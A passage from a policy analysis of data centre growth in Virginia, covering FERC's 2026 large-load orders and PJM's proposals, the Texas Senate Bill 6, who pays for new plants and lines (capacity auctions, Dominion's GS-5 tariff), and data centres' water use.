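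FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments. Microsoft and the data centre developer Vantage were among the many companies that favoured clear and consistent rules. State regulators objected that connecting a retail customer is their responsibility. Groups representing cooperatives and municipal utilities feared that their members would have to pay for grid upgrades if the forecast demand never arrived. Vistra, a power producer, argued that PJM and the transmission owners decide which upgrades a load needs through processes that are not in the tariff, which makes the decisions harder to challenge at FERC.

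FERC agreed that reform was urgent but did not write the national rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026), FERC considered ordinary rulemaking too inefficient and chose to deal with each grid operator separately.

### FERC's orders of 18 June 2026

FERC began with data centres that share a power plant's connection to the grid, an arrangement called co-location. In December 2025 it ruled that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable because the tariff had unclear terms for these sites and no service for customers willing to limit their use of the grid. FERC ordered PJM to offer three new services. One provides interruptible power until grid upgrades are finished. Another guarantees supply up to a fixed amount, and the third provides a fixed amount that PJM may interrupt. For example, a 500 MW data centre beside a power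 plant could reserve 200 MW of guaranteed supply. PJM would have to plan the grid for only 200 MW, and the data centre would have to cut its use by 300 MW if the plant failed.

On 18 June 2026 FERC set terms for these services and turned to large loads that stand apart from power plants. It issued orders to all six regional grid operators that it regulates. The legal basis was section 206 of the Federal Power Act, under which FERC can replace a tariff that it finds unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. These were "show cause" orders, which means that FERC stated its concerns and each operator had to defend its tariff or explain how it would fix it. PJM and its transmission owners had to respond on four subjects:

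- how utilities apply for transmission service for a large load, how PJM studies the request, and what the site must do once it is running
- how much the necessary upgrades cost, with a standard agreement to recover the money
- what service PJM offers for loads that are willing to cut their use
- what terms apply to power plants that serve a data centre nearby or on the same site.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition covers the combined demand at a single site, so an owner could not avoid it by dividing a campus among several substations. FERC also told PJM to minimise disruption to existing agreements. The new rules would therefore matter most for the roughly 42 GW in Dominion's pipeline that has no service agreement yet, though some of those projects could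 still finish under the old terms.

The Department of Energy (2026) published statements welcoming FERC's orders, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

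Energy analysts said that FERC's narrower approach also shielded it, for the time being, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (Bloomberg Law, *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). A national rule on connecting retail customers would almost certainly have brought such a lawsuit. But Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

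### The plan FERC rejected in October

PJM was already working on its own response to a more immediate shortage of power. It expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centres, and has since lowered its 2030 forecast by only 875 MW. Its capacity auction for 2027/28 fell 6.6 GW short of what it needed for reliability, as FERC (2026) noted when it approved a faster route for new power plants.

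On 16 January 2026 PJM's board announced that data centre companies could choose to bring new generation to match their demand. PJM would also connect power plants faster and buy extra capacity if its market did not provide enough. Some new large users would have to accept interruptions in specific circumstances, with PJM cutting their supply before it called on customers it pays to reduce demand. The same day, governors of all 13 states in PJM's region met White House officials and issued a similar list of principles. They wanted the cost of the extra capacity to fall on suppliers of new data centres that had neither obtained their own capacity nor agreed to interruption.

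By July the interruption plan had become the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy Executive Summary* (2026) explains that large loads could connect without bringing new capacity, but would have to reduce their demand or switch to backup power in limited circumstances. Companion rules, called Bring Your Own New Capacity, covered companies that supplied matching generation.

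FERC rejected both on 9 October. It accepted only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads. The rest either appeared to be outside FERC's jurisdiction, or PJM had not shown that it was just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. Howland reported that FERC saw an intrusion on state authority. This is probably because the conditions under which a utility may cut off a retail customer are part of retail service.

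FERC had approved interruptible service in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains. Large loads there can use it for up to seven years while they wait for permanent supply. A utility requests the service to connect a data centre early and accepts the risk of interruption in exchange. PJM's plan would have imposed interruption on loads without matching capacity, even if the lines serving them were adequate. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two decisions, although the regions' markets also differ in other ways.

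PJM's remaining measures deal with supply. FERC has approved a fast track for connecting up to ten large generation projects a year to the grid, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). In September FERC accepted PJM's plan to buy extra capacity but suspended the plan for five months, partly because of questions about how to divide the cost.

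### PJM's November proposal

The June orders gave grid operators 60 days to respond and let them ask for a pause of up to 90 more. On 16 November, about when that extended period ended, PJM filed a proposal to study requests from large loads and power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five sets of reforms.

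A joint study can avoid unnecessary construction. Suppose a 400 MW data centre and a 400 MW gas plant are proposed two substations apart. If grid planners study them separately, they have to find a way to bring 400 MW to the data centre from elsewhere and a way to carry 400 MW away from the plant, and each might require a new line. Studying the two together would show that most of the power travels only the short distance between them.

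The saving is smaller than it looks because the plant will sometimes break down, and the data centre must then draw 400 MW from the rest of the grid or stop. Planners can leave out the long line only if the data centre accepts power cuts or has enough backup power. SPP already runs a similar process for power plants limited to serving a large load no more than two substations away.

A one-year review would also do little to shorten the years it takes to build a major power line. In Northern Virginia, the proposal would help mainly where a joint study shows that a line is unnecessary.

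FERC allowed 30 days for comments on the grid operators' responses, so the period for objections was still open in early December. PJM's proposal has a stronger legal basis than the plan FERC rejected, because it concerns the studies behind transmission service, over which FERC claimed exclusive authority in June.

### Should data centres have to bring power or accept interruption?

The argument for such a requirement is that developers can finish a data centre well before the power plants to supply it are ready. If PJM runs short in the meantime, it has to cut someone's supply, and homes and hospitals did not cause the shortage. Existing customers had no choice in the matter, but a company that chooses to connect early can plan for interruptions, install batteries and schedule work that can wait.

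Interruptible service can also benefit developers. Under PJM's older rules, a large data centre would probably have had to wait for every necessary grid upgrade before taking full service. With interruptible service, it can start sooner, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. An AI company may value 80 per cent of its planned power in 2028 more than all of it in 2032.

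A strong objection to a requirement for new customers alone is that it treats identical buildings differently. Under PJM's plan, a data centre that opened in 2028 could lose power while one next door, open since 2024, kept running, even though both were adding the same amount to demand. Supporters can answer that the newer owner knew the terms before investing. That is reasonable for a company that can build elsewhere, but less so for a cloud company that has to expand close to its existing sites.

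Bringing new generation is also difficult. Gas turbines are scarce, and a plant connected to the grid must go through PJM's process. Oklo, a nuclear developer, entered a 750 MW project in April 2026. PJM removed it in August because it considered the application deficient, and FERC upheld the decision. The largest technology companies can finance a plant and wait for it, but a small colocation company may not be able to, so a strict rule could favour the biggest firms.

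The amount a company must bring also depends on how PJM counts it. At PJM's 59 per cent rating for four-hour batteries, a 500 MW data centre that relied on them alone would need

500 MW ÷ 0.59 = 847 MW

of batteries, before any reserve. And a new plant in Ohio could help PJM's regional total without relieving an overloaded line in Loudoun.

If data centres in Virginia agreed to have their power interrupted, many would start their diesel generators. This could conflict with the state's limits on running generators unless the state treated a power shortage as an emergency. Regular use would also worsen air pollution near the sites.

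On balance, there is a strong case for connecting data centres earlier if they agree to have their power interrupted, because they accept the risk knowingly and the grid gains flexibility. The case for requiring every new data centre to bring its own generation is weaker. This would protect other customers if the plants arrived on time, but a developer controls neither the supply of turbines nor PJM's process. The case for requiring data centres to cut demand in rare emergencies falls between the two, and Texas law now includes such a requirement.

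### The Texas law

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It applies to new loads of 75 MW or more on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. These conditions discourage the duplicate and speculative requests that inflate forecasts in Virginia.

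Large loads that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that allows them to be disconnected when ERCOT has to cut customers' supply in a severe shortage. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell sites with backup generators to run them or reduce demand. If a data centre wants to take power directly from an existing plant, state regulators can approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. The law does not require data centres to supply their own power.

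| Arrangement | Loads covered | When they can lose supply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP's conditional service | Large loads whose utilities request it | While waiting for permanent supply, for up to seven years | Approved |
| PJM's interim service for co-located loads | Those whose utilities choose it | While waiting for grid upgrades | FERC set the terms in June |
| PJM's interim resource adequacy service | New large loads without matching capacity | During shortages of generation | Rejected |
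| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New loads of 75 MW or more | During grid emergencies | In force |

Texas could settle all this in a single law because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from other states' grids, and FERC does not regulate its wholesale market or transmission rates. Virginia has less freedom, but FERC's October decision suggests Virginia could adopt part of the Texas model. If interruption is a term of retail service, the General Assembly or the SCC could require new large customers to accept it.

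However, Virginia would be acting alone in a grid shared by 13 states. Its data centres might have to cut demand during a shortage caused partly by growth in Ohio, while Ohio's data centres kept running. A regional rule would avoid this, but PJM would need either a version that FERC considers within its powers or the agreement of every state.

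## Who pays for the new power plants and lines?

Data centres pay for much of what utilities build to serve them, and other customers pay for the rest. Utilities spread the cost of power plants and high-voltage lines over everyone who uses them, and growing demand also raises the price of power throughout PJM's region. JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying their full cost of service in 2024, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. From January 2027, Dominion will require its largest new customers to sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments. The contracts protect other customers if a data centre closes or uses less power than planned, but they do little to limit rising power prices.

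### From a utility's costs to a household bill

A household's electricity bill covers the costs of generation (building and running power plants and buying power from others), transmission (high-voltage lines) and distribution (local substations and street-level lines). Utilities sort their customers into classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users, and set rates so that each class pays roughly what it costs to serve. The SCC reviews Dominion's rates every one or two years.

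Distribution costs are the easiest to assign. Most data centres are too big for the local network, so they connect to a transmission line through a substation that serves only one or a few customers. Dominion's contracts require data centres to pay the full cost of that substation, and the cooperatives charge them for it directly.

Power plants and main lines serve all of a utility's customers, so the utility needs a formula to divide the cost among them. JLARC reports the cost shares Dominion was using in 2024.

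| Customer class | Share of generation costs | Share of transmission costs |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 41% | 55% |
| Small and medium-sized non-residential customers | 19% | 17% |
| Large customers on lower-voltage supply | 15% | 11% |
| Large customers on higher-voltage supply, including most data centres | 26% | 16% |

The formula a utility uses to divide its costs matters because data centres use nearly the same power all year, while household demand rises and falls with the weather. Suppose households draw 300 MW in the busiest hour of July and 150 MW in the busiest hour of April, and data centres draw 100 MW in both. If the utility divides its costs according to July's demand alone, data centres pay 25 per cent (100 ÷ 400). If it counts both months, they pay 31 per cent (200 ÷ 650). Both formulas are defensible, because the July peak determines how much the utility must build, but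 customers use the plants and lines in April too. In 2019 Dominion changed how it divides transmission costs, with FERC's approval, and households' transmission costs fell by about 10 per cent.

### A full share of a growing total

JLARC's consultants independently calculated the cost of serving each class of customer. Their results for Dominion closely matched the company's own, and they found that two cooperatives with many data centres also charged those data centres appropriately. The consultants then modelled future bills for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. In 2023, such a household paid Dominion $90 a month for generation and transmission. The table shows how much data centre growth would add to that $90, in 2024 dollars.

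| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Full demand, clean energy law met | $23 | $37 |
| Full demand, law set aside | $22 | $33 |
| Half demand, law met | $7 | $14 |
| Half demand, law set aside | $6 | $14 |

By 2040 this part of the bill would be 16 to 41 per cent higher, before inflation. The estimates exclude distribution and many local transmission lines. The latest demand forecasts fall between the two cases, so an increase between $14 and $37 is more likely than either extreme.

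People often quote one of these findings without the other, as if they conflicted. The first concerns how utilities divide their costs, and the second concerns how large those costs will become. Imagine a utility that spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so that its customers pay an average of 10 cents per kWh. Data centres then arrive and use another 5 TWh, which requires plants and lines costing $800 million a year. The new average price is

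($1,000 million + $800 million) ÷ 15 TWh = 12 cents per kWh.

The utility spent $800 million to serve the data centres. They pay $600 million, and its older customers pay the other $200 million. By the usual standard the data centres are still paying in full, because they use a third of the electricity and pay a third of the total cost.

New construction is only one reason JLARC expects bills to rise. Power also becomes more expensive for everyone when supply can't keep up with demand, and a state that imports more of its electricity is more exposed to price spikes. Virginia could not avoid all of these increases by slowing data centre growth, because data centres that went to Ohio instead would raise prices across the same regional market.

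### When a large customer lowers rates

The same arithmetic can work in households' favour. If the imaginary utility already had spare plants and lines, it might spend only $200 million more a year, mostly on fuel. The average price would then be

($1,000 million + $200 million) ÷ 15 TWh = 8 cents per kWh,

because more customers would share the fixed costs. This is the best argument that data centres can help other customers, and past experience partly supports it. JLARC notes that factories and other large users have not historically raised other customers' costs, because they arrived gradually and the grid had room for them.

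Virginia no longer has enough spare grid capacity to meet even half of unconstrained demand without building many new power plants and lines. A data centre that cuts its use at peak hours requires less new construction and still pays towards the grid all year.

### What Dominion's customers pay now

Newer figures cast some doubt on the finding that data centres pay their full cost. JLARC examined Dominion's largest customers as a single class. For its 2025 rate case, Dominion separated customers that use 25 MW or more at a steady rate, which fits big data centres. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) gives the 2024 rate of return from each group, meaning the money left after expenses as a percentage of the capital Dominion invested to serve that group.

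| Customers | Overall return | Return on transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Steady users of 25 MW or more | 6.28% | 3.01% |
| Others in the same class | 20.75% | 22.41% |

Only outdoor lighting brought Dominion a lower return than the biggest data centres. The class as a whole could therefore pay its way while these data centres contributed much less than other large businesses. They still covered their running costs and some of the return on capital. The transmission figures are less reliable because the study split costs using a different formula from the one used to set actual transmission rates.

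The same order raised household bills. A household using 1,000 kWh a month paid $149.92 in July 2025. The SCC approved increases of about $11.24 a month for 2026 and another $2.36 for 2027, less than Dominion had requested. Many people told the SCC that the main purpose of the increase was to subsidise data centres. The SCC replied that inflation had raised utilities' material and labour costs, as it had for other businesses. It did not calculate how much of the increase data centres had caused, so the higher bills alone do not show whether households are subsidising them.

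### How PJM's capacity auction works

Some of the increase in power prices comes from PJM's capacity market, in which power plants earn money for being available in a future year. The auction has five steps:

1. PJM forecasts the region's peak demand for a year beginning on 1 June and adds a reserve, currently 20 per cent.
2. It draws up a demand curve, which sets a higher price when capacity is scarce and a lower one when it is plentiful.
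3. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do customers who promise to cut their use in an emergency. PJM counts only the part of each plant's output that it expects to be available when the grid is most at risk.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until supply meets the demand curve. The price at that point goes to every accepted offer, including those from plants that would have taken less.
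5. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity their customers need and pass on the cost.

Every accepted plant receives the same price, so a small shortage can be very expensive. An extra 1,000 MW of demand raises the price of all the other capacity in the auction, which totalled about 138,000 MW in the latest one.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the price across most of the region for each year, in dollars per MW per day. Multiplying by 365 gives the yearly cost. For the latest auction, held in July 2026, this is

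$325 × 365 = $118,625 per MW.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Yearly cost per MW | Auction total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $10,600 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $98,500 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $120,100 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $121,700 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $118,600 | $16.4 billion |

The totals for 2024/25 and 2025/26 are not quite comparable, because Dominion's zone met its needs outside the auction until 2025/26.

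Capacity for a household with a peak demand of 2.5 kW would cost about $25 a month at the latest price, compared with about $2 in 2024/25. Few Dominion households will see an increase that large, because Dominion owns many power plants and customers are not exposed to the auction price for supply that comes from their supplier's own plants or long-term contracts (PJM, 2026). Dominion has to buy the rest of its capacity. Businesses that pay the full price are much more exposed. An executive at Unison Energy estimated that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly charge would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

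### How much of the price did data centres cause?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres and compares that with the actual cost. By this method, data centres caused $6.3 billion, or 38 per cent, of the cost of the latest auction. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that the figure for the last four auctions combined is $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent.

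Most of this money is for data centres that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that in the auction for 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for buildings that might open in time for the delivery year. Customers therefore pay more because of a forecast, and if it is too high, they will have paid for capacity that no one needed.

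Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They published the analysis through SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own energy model.

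PJM's records show that its assumptions affect how much capacity owners can offer. For 2025/26 it adopted a new way of rating plants' reliability, which partly explains why owners had less to offer. In the latest auction, accepted gas capacity rose by more than 5,600 MW, mainly because of higher ratings, conversions from coal and the return of plants that had not taken part the year before. New plants and upgrades of every kind added only 525 MW.

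These explanations are compatible. When capacity is scarce, either less demand or a higher rating for existing plants would lower the price, so the savings attributed to each cause can overlap and should not be added together. The monitor's figure is a reasonable estimate of what customers would have saved if the data centres had not been in the forecast and everything else had stayed the same, but it doesn't show that data centres were the only cause. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to both the surge in data centre demand and problems in global supply chains. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the State of New Jersey, adds that investors are reluctant to build plants while data centre growth is uncertain and PJM keeps considering changes to its rules.

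Data centres also look less significant as a share of all wholesale costs, which include electricity and transmission as well as capacity. These costs rose by 46 per cent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 covered by the monitor's August report, and data centre load made up 9 per cent of them (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

### The price cap

Prices would have risen further without a cap of about $325 per MW-day, which resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. A floor of about $175 protects plant owners if prices collapse. The limits have applied to three auctions and will apply to a fourth. PJM reran the auctions without them, using the same offers.

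| Delivery year | Price with cap | Simulated price without cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

Without the cap, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than it did. The cap also lowers the monitor's estimate, because the price could not rise enough to reflect all the extra demand.

Critics say a cap discourages companies from building the plants that would end the shortage. One market observer warned in Utility Dive of an "intervention doom loop", in which each attempt to lower prices leads to another. The simulation offers only limited support for this. Without the cap, PJM would have bought just 77 MW more in the latest auction, because almost every available plant had already won a place. But the simulation could not include plants that owners might have planned if they had expected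 years of higher prices. Even with the cap, customers were paying more than 11 times the 2024/25 price, and PJM still ended up 6,831 MW short of its target.

The next auction, for 2029/30, was due in December 2026. In November the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone it until data centres were removed from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

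Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from the cost of supplying data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because all customers buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation, or to buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts.

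PJM plans to buy extra capacity and charge the cost to the large loads behind the shortage. After FERC suspended the plan, PJM (2026) filed an amended version on 29 October, with a start date of 1 March 2027. The amended plan would not change who pays for the capacity PJM has already bought.

### Paying for plants and lines that nobody uses

A utility recovers the cost of a power plant or transmission line over 20 to 40 years. If it builds for a data centre that closes after ten years, or that never uses the power it requested, the remaining customers must pay the unrecovered costs, which regulators call stranded costs. The risk is greater with data centres than with most industries because a few companies account for so much of the demand. JLARC gives the example of a large technology company whose AI products fail or that stops developing new ones.

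This risk is greater for lines than for power plants, because a plant's output can be sold elsewhere in PJM's market, while a line to an empty campus may have no other use. Dominion says it builds transmission only for the demand it expects to meter, so if data centres in an area have requested 2,000 MW but it forecasts 1,000 MW, it builds for 1,000 MW. When the SCC set rates in the 2025 rate case, it included Dominion's planned spending for data centres only for projects backed by a signed service agreement or a construction letter, though Dominion can recover reasonable spending on other projects later.

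Electric cooperatives buy most of the power for their data centres rather than building plants, but they have much smaller financial reserves. Data centres could account for at least 80 per cent of electricity sales at three Virginia cooperatives by 2030 under JLARC's half-demand forecast. A single large unpaid bill could bankrupt one of these cooperatives, and its other members would have to cover any amount the cooperative could not recover.

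### Minimum payments in Ohio and Virginia

Utilities have responded with special tariffs that make large customers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, proposed one of the best-known. As JLARC described it in 2024, data centres of more than 25 MW would pay for at least 85 per cent of the energy they said they needed, for at least 12 years. Ohio's utility regulator approved a version of the tariff in July 2025, and requests for power then fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. An 85 per cent minimum would do little to deter a developer that expects to fill its building, so many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative or duplicates. Some may have been real projects that moved to another state.

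Dominion's version is a new rate class called GS-5, which starts on 1 January 2027. It covers customers that reserve or use at least 25 MW on one site and whose average use is at least 75 per cent of their peak. The SCC approved these main terms:

- **Contract:** 14 years, including up to four years in which the customer builds up to full demand.
- **Minimum payments:** 85 per cent of contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and 60 per cent for generation.
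- **Leaving early:** an exit fee equal to the minimum payments for the rest of the contract, less any capacity that another customer takes over.
- **Collateral:** $1.5 million per MW, or up to 70 per cent less for customers with good credit. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of it each year.

Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 MW but uses only 40 MW, and that transmission and distribution together cost $10,000 per MW a month, a figure chosen for simplicity. On actual use it would pay $400,000 a month. Under GS-5 it owes

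100 MW × 0.85 × $10,000 = $850,000 a month.

The extra $450,000 is for 45 MW of wire capacity that the data centre reserved but does not use. The data centre also pays for at least 60 MW of generation, which is 20 MW more than it uses. If it closed with eight years left on the contract and no one took over its capacity, it would owe 96 monthly payments of $850,000, or $81.6 million, for the wires alone.

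These terms also impose costs on developers. The collateral for a 100 MW site starts at $150 million, or $45 million with the full credit reduction, which is a much heavier burden for a small colocation company than for Amazon or Google. The SCC lets customers who give three years' notice cut their contracted demand by 20 per cent without charge, and by another 30 per cent if someone else takes the capacity. For the 100 MW site, a reduction to 80 MW would lower the minimum for wires from 85 to 68 MW.

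### What the new contracts leave out

Customers that sign service agreements before 2027 avoid the 14-year term and the collateral, and Dominion already has more than 12 GW under such agreements. The minimum payments, however, exempt only customers that were taking service before 2016 and some that buy their generation elsewhere. The generation minimum does not include the cost of PJM capacity, so if Dominion buys capacity for a data centre that turns out to need less, other customers may have to pay for it.

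The contracts are also much shorter than the life of the equipment. If Dominion recovers the cost of a line in equal instalments over 40 years, it will have recovered only 35 per cent when a 14-year contract ends. The customer must keep making minimum payments for as long as it stays, but after 14 years it can leave without an exit fee.

Some data centres pay Dominion a generation rate that follows wholesale prices instead of the cost of its own plants. If wholesale prices stayed below that cost for long, these customers would pay less than their share of it. The SCC told Dominion to limit these arrangements to the amount of power and capacity it has to buy on the market anyway.

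Minimum payments do not protect other customers when a data centre uses all the power it ordered. The data centre pays the standard rates and owes nothing extra, but the plants and lines built for it can still raise the average cost for everyone, as in the 12-cent example. To protect households from that increase, regulators would have to assign data centres a larger share of the cost of new plants and lines. The SCC has ordered Dominion to prepare three alternative ways of dividing plant costs for its 2027 rate review. One of these could count demand at the peaks of six or more months, which would tend to raise the share paid by customers with steady demand. The SCC also asked for alternative ways of dividing transmission costs in Dominion's next annual transmission filing.

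Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticised the SCC for postponing the decision on generation costs while household bills were already rising. Waiting is defensible, because a formula that assigns data centres too much of the cost would make them subsidise other customers, and the SCC will have two more years of evidence when it decides. Meanwhile, though, Dominion is committing to plants and lines, and households will pay for part of them under the existing formula.

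## How much water do data centres use, and where is it a problem?

Most data centres in Virginia use little water for their size. The whole industry used about 2.1 billion US gallons (8 billion litres) in 2023, less than 0.5 per cent of all water withdrawn in the state, according to JLARC. But a few buildings account for much of that total, and demand peaks on hot days, when rivers are low. Almost any site can be cooled with very little water, but this usually takes more electricity, which is also in short supply in Northern Virginia.

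### How heat leaves the building

A site's water use depends mainly on the outdoor equipment that releases its heat. A litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat as it evaporates. A site that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate

1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.5 litres for each kWh of electricity it used.

Few sites come close to this over a year, because outdoor air can provide much of the cooling in cool weather. Prince William County (2024) lists the first three systems in the table, and the fourth suits racks of AI chips.

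| System | How it removes heat | Water | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaporative | Fans draw outdoor air through wet pads and into the server rooms | High in hot weather | Low |
| Indirect evaporative | Water evaporates outdoors and cools separate air or water that circulates inside | High in hot weather | Low to moderate |
| Air-cooled chillers | Refrigeration moves heat from a sealed water loop to outdoor air | Very low once the loop is full | High, especially on hot days |
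| Liquid cooling with dry coolers | Warm liquid from the chips passes through outdoor radiators | Very low once the loop is full | Low, except when the weather is too hot for radiators alone |

Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, which means only that the same liquid keeps circulating inside the building. The loop still has to pass its heat to outdoor equipment, which can be a cooling tower that evaporates water all summer. A county that wants to know how much water a site will use therefore has to ask about that equipment too.

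The University of Georgia's *How data centers impact surface and ground waters* explains that saving water often means using more electricity. A site that relies on chillers draws the most extra power on hot afternoons, when the grid is under strain. Liquid cooling can avoid much of this trade-off because the liquid can still cool the chips when it is warmer than 40°C, and outdoor air can usually cool liquid that warm without refrigeration. Ordinary servers, which fill most buildings in Northern Virginia, need much cooler air.

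About 40 per cent of data centres in the region use only air cooling, and many others cool by evaporating water in summer and using outdoor air in winter. These findings come from *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), by the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB), which helps Washington's water suppliers plan for droughts.

### What counts as water use

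Withdrawal is the water taken from a river or aquifer, and consumption is the part that does not return. A household sends most of its water back through the sewer and a treatment plant, while evaporative cooling releases most of its water into the air. ICPRB assumes that data centres consume 75 per cent of the water they use. Operators drain much of the rest from the cooling system because evaporation leaves minerals behind. This drained water usually goes to the public sewer, and little data exists on the chemicals it may contain, according to *What we know and don’t know about data center water discharge* (Heckt, 2026).

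Around Washington, data centres account for 1 per cent of water withdrawals but 9 per cent of water consumption over the year, and up to 12 per cent in summer.

Some sites use reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater that usually doesn't meet drinking standards. This saves drinking water, but reclaimed water that evaporates doesn't return to the river. If the treatment plant would otherwise have released it upstream of a city's intake, the city has less water available.

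Power plants also evaporate water to make the electricity that data centres use. Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, while the power plants supplying them consumed nearly 800 billion, or about 4.5 litres per kWh. The plant may be on a different river from the data centre, and the amount of water varies greatly with the type of plant. Virginia's total water use has fallen even as data centres have used more, mainly because coal plants have closed, according to state reports cited in *Data centers are drinking more water, but overall water use in Virginia* (Yancey, 2026). If growing demand keeps the remaining coal plants open for longer, it will delay the water savings from closing them.

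### A 100 MW site

A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. If it evaporates one litre per kWh, its yearly consumption is

876 million kWh × 1 litre = 876 million litres,

or 2.4 million litres (634,000 gallons) a day. The table compares this with ICPRB's rates, which come largely from utility records, and with the 0.18 that Amazon's cloud business reported for 2023 in ITPro's *Data center water consumption is spiraling out of control*. ICPRB's rates are per megawatt of estimated demand, so the conversion to litres per kWh is approximate.

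| Rate | Litres per kWh | Gallons a day at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest typical yearly average for a site | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| Average for the Potomac basin | 0.13 | 80,000 |
| Amazon's cloud business, 2023 | 0.18 | 114,000 |
| Highest typical yearly average for a site | 0.25 | 160,000 |
| One litre per kWh | 1.00 | 634,000 |
| Evaporative cooling on a peak day | 1.34 | 850,000 |

Some buildings use one litre of water per kWh, about eight times the regional average. The largest user JLARC found took 243 million gallons in 2023, or 666,000 gallons a day.

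Even at this high rate, the site would need only about 3 per cent of the 20 million gallons a day that Loudoun Water, the county's main water utility, can treat at its Trap Rock plant (Loudoun Water, 2026). It would use as much water as about 1,900 households, based on the household figure in *Groundwater Supply East of Interstate 95* (2026), a study by Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). By JLARC's measure, it would use as much electricity as 40,000 households.

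The same site shows how much water a switch to air cooling would really save. Suppose it stops evaporating 2.4 million litres a day but uses 10 per cent more electricity. At the national average for power plants, the extra electricity would consume

240,000 kWh × 4.5 litres = 1.08 million litres a day.

So the switch would still save water overall, but only about half as much as the site's meter would show. If the extra power came from wind or solar farms, almost all of the metered saving would remain.

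### What Virginia's buildings use

JLARC collected figures from the utilities that serve most of the state's data centres. Most buildings used no more water than an average large office building (6.7 million gallons a year), and some used less than a typical household. Eleven used more than 50 million gallons each. Together, these eleven accounted for more than a third of the industry's total, even if ten of them are counted at only 50 million gallons each.

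Prince William Water says the average data centre building uses 13,600 gallons of water a day and the highest user 102,000. In Henrico County, apartment complexes and hospitals use the most water, and food, drink and drug manufacturers also use more than data centres, according to Axios' *Drought puts new focus on data centers' water use* (2026). Experts told Axios that concern about water largely stands in for wider worries about the industry.

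JLARC's figures are from 2023, before many of the largest AI sites opened. They omit some data centres, and some totals are approximate. Each figure covers a single building, so a campus of ten buildings with ordinary water use could still be one of a utility's largest customers. Data centres' share of water use, excluding reclaimed water, ranged from 0.2 to 21 per cent at the six utilities JLARC reviewed.

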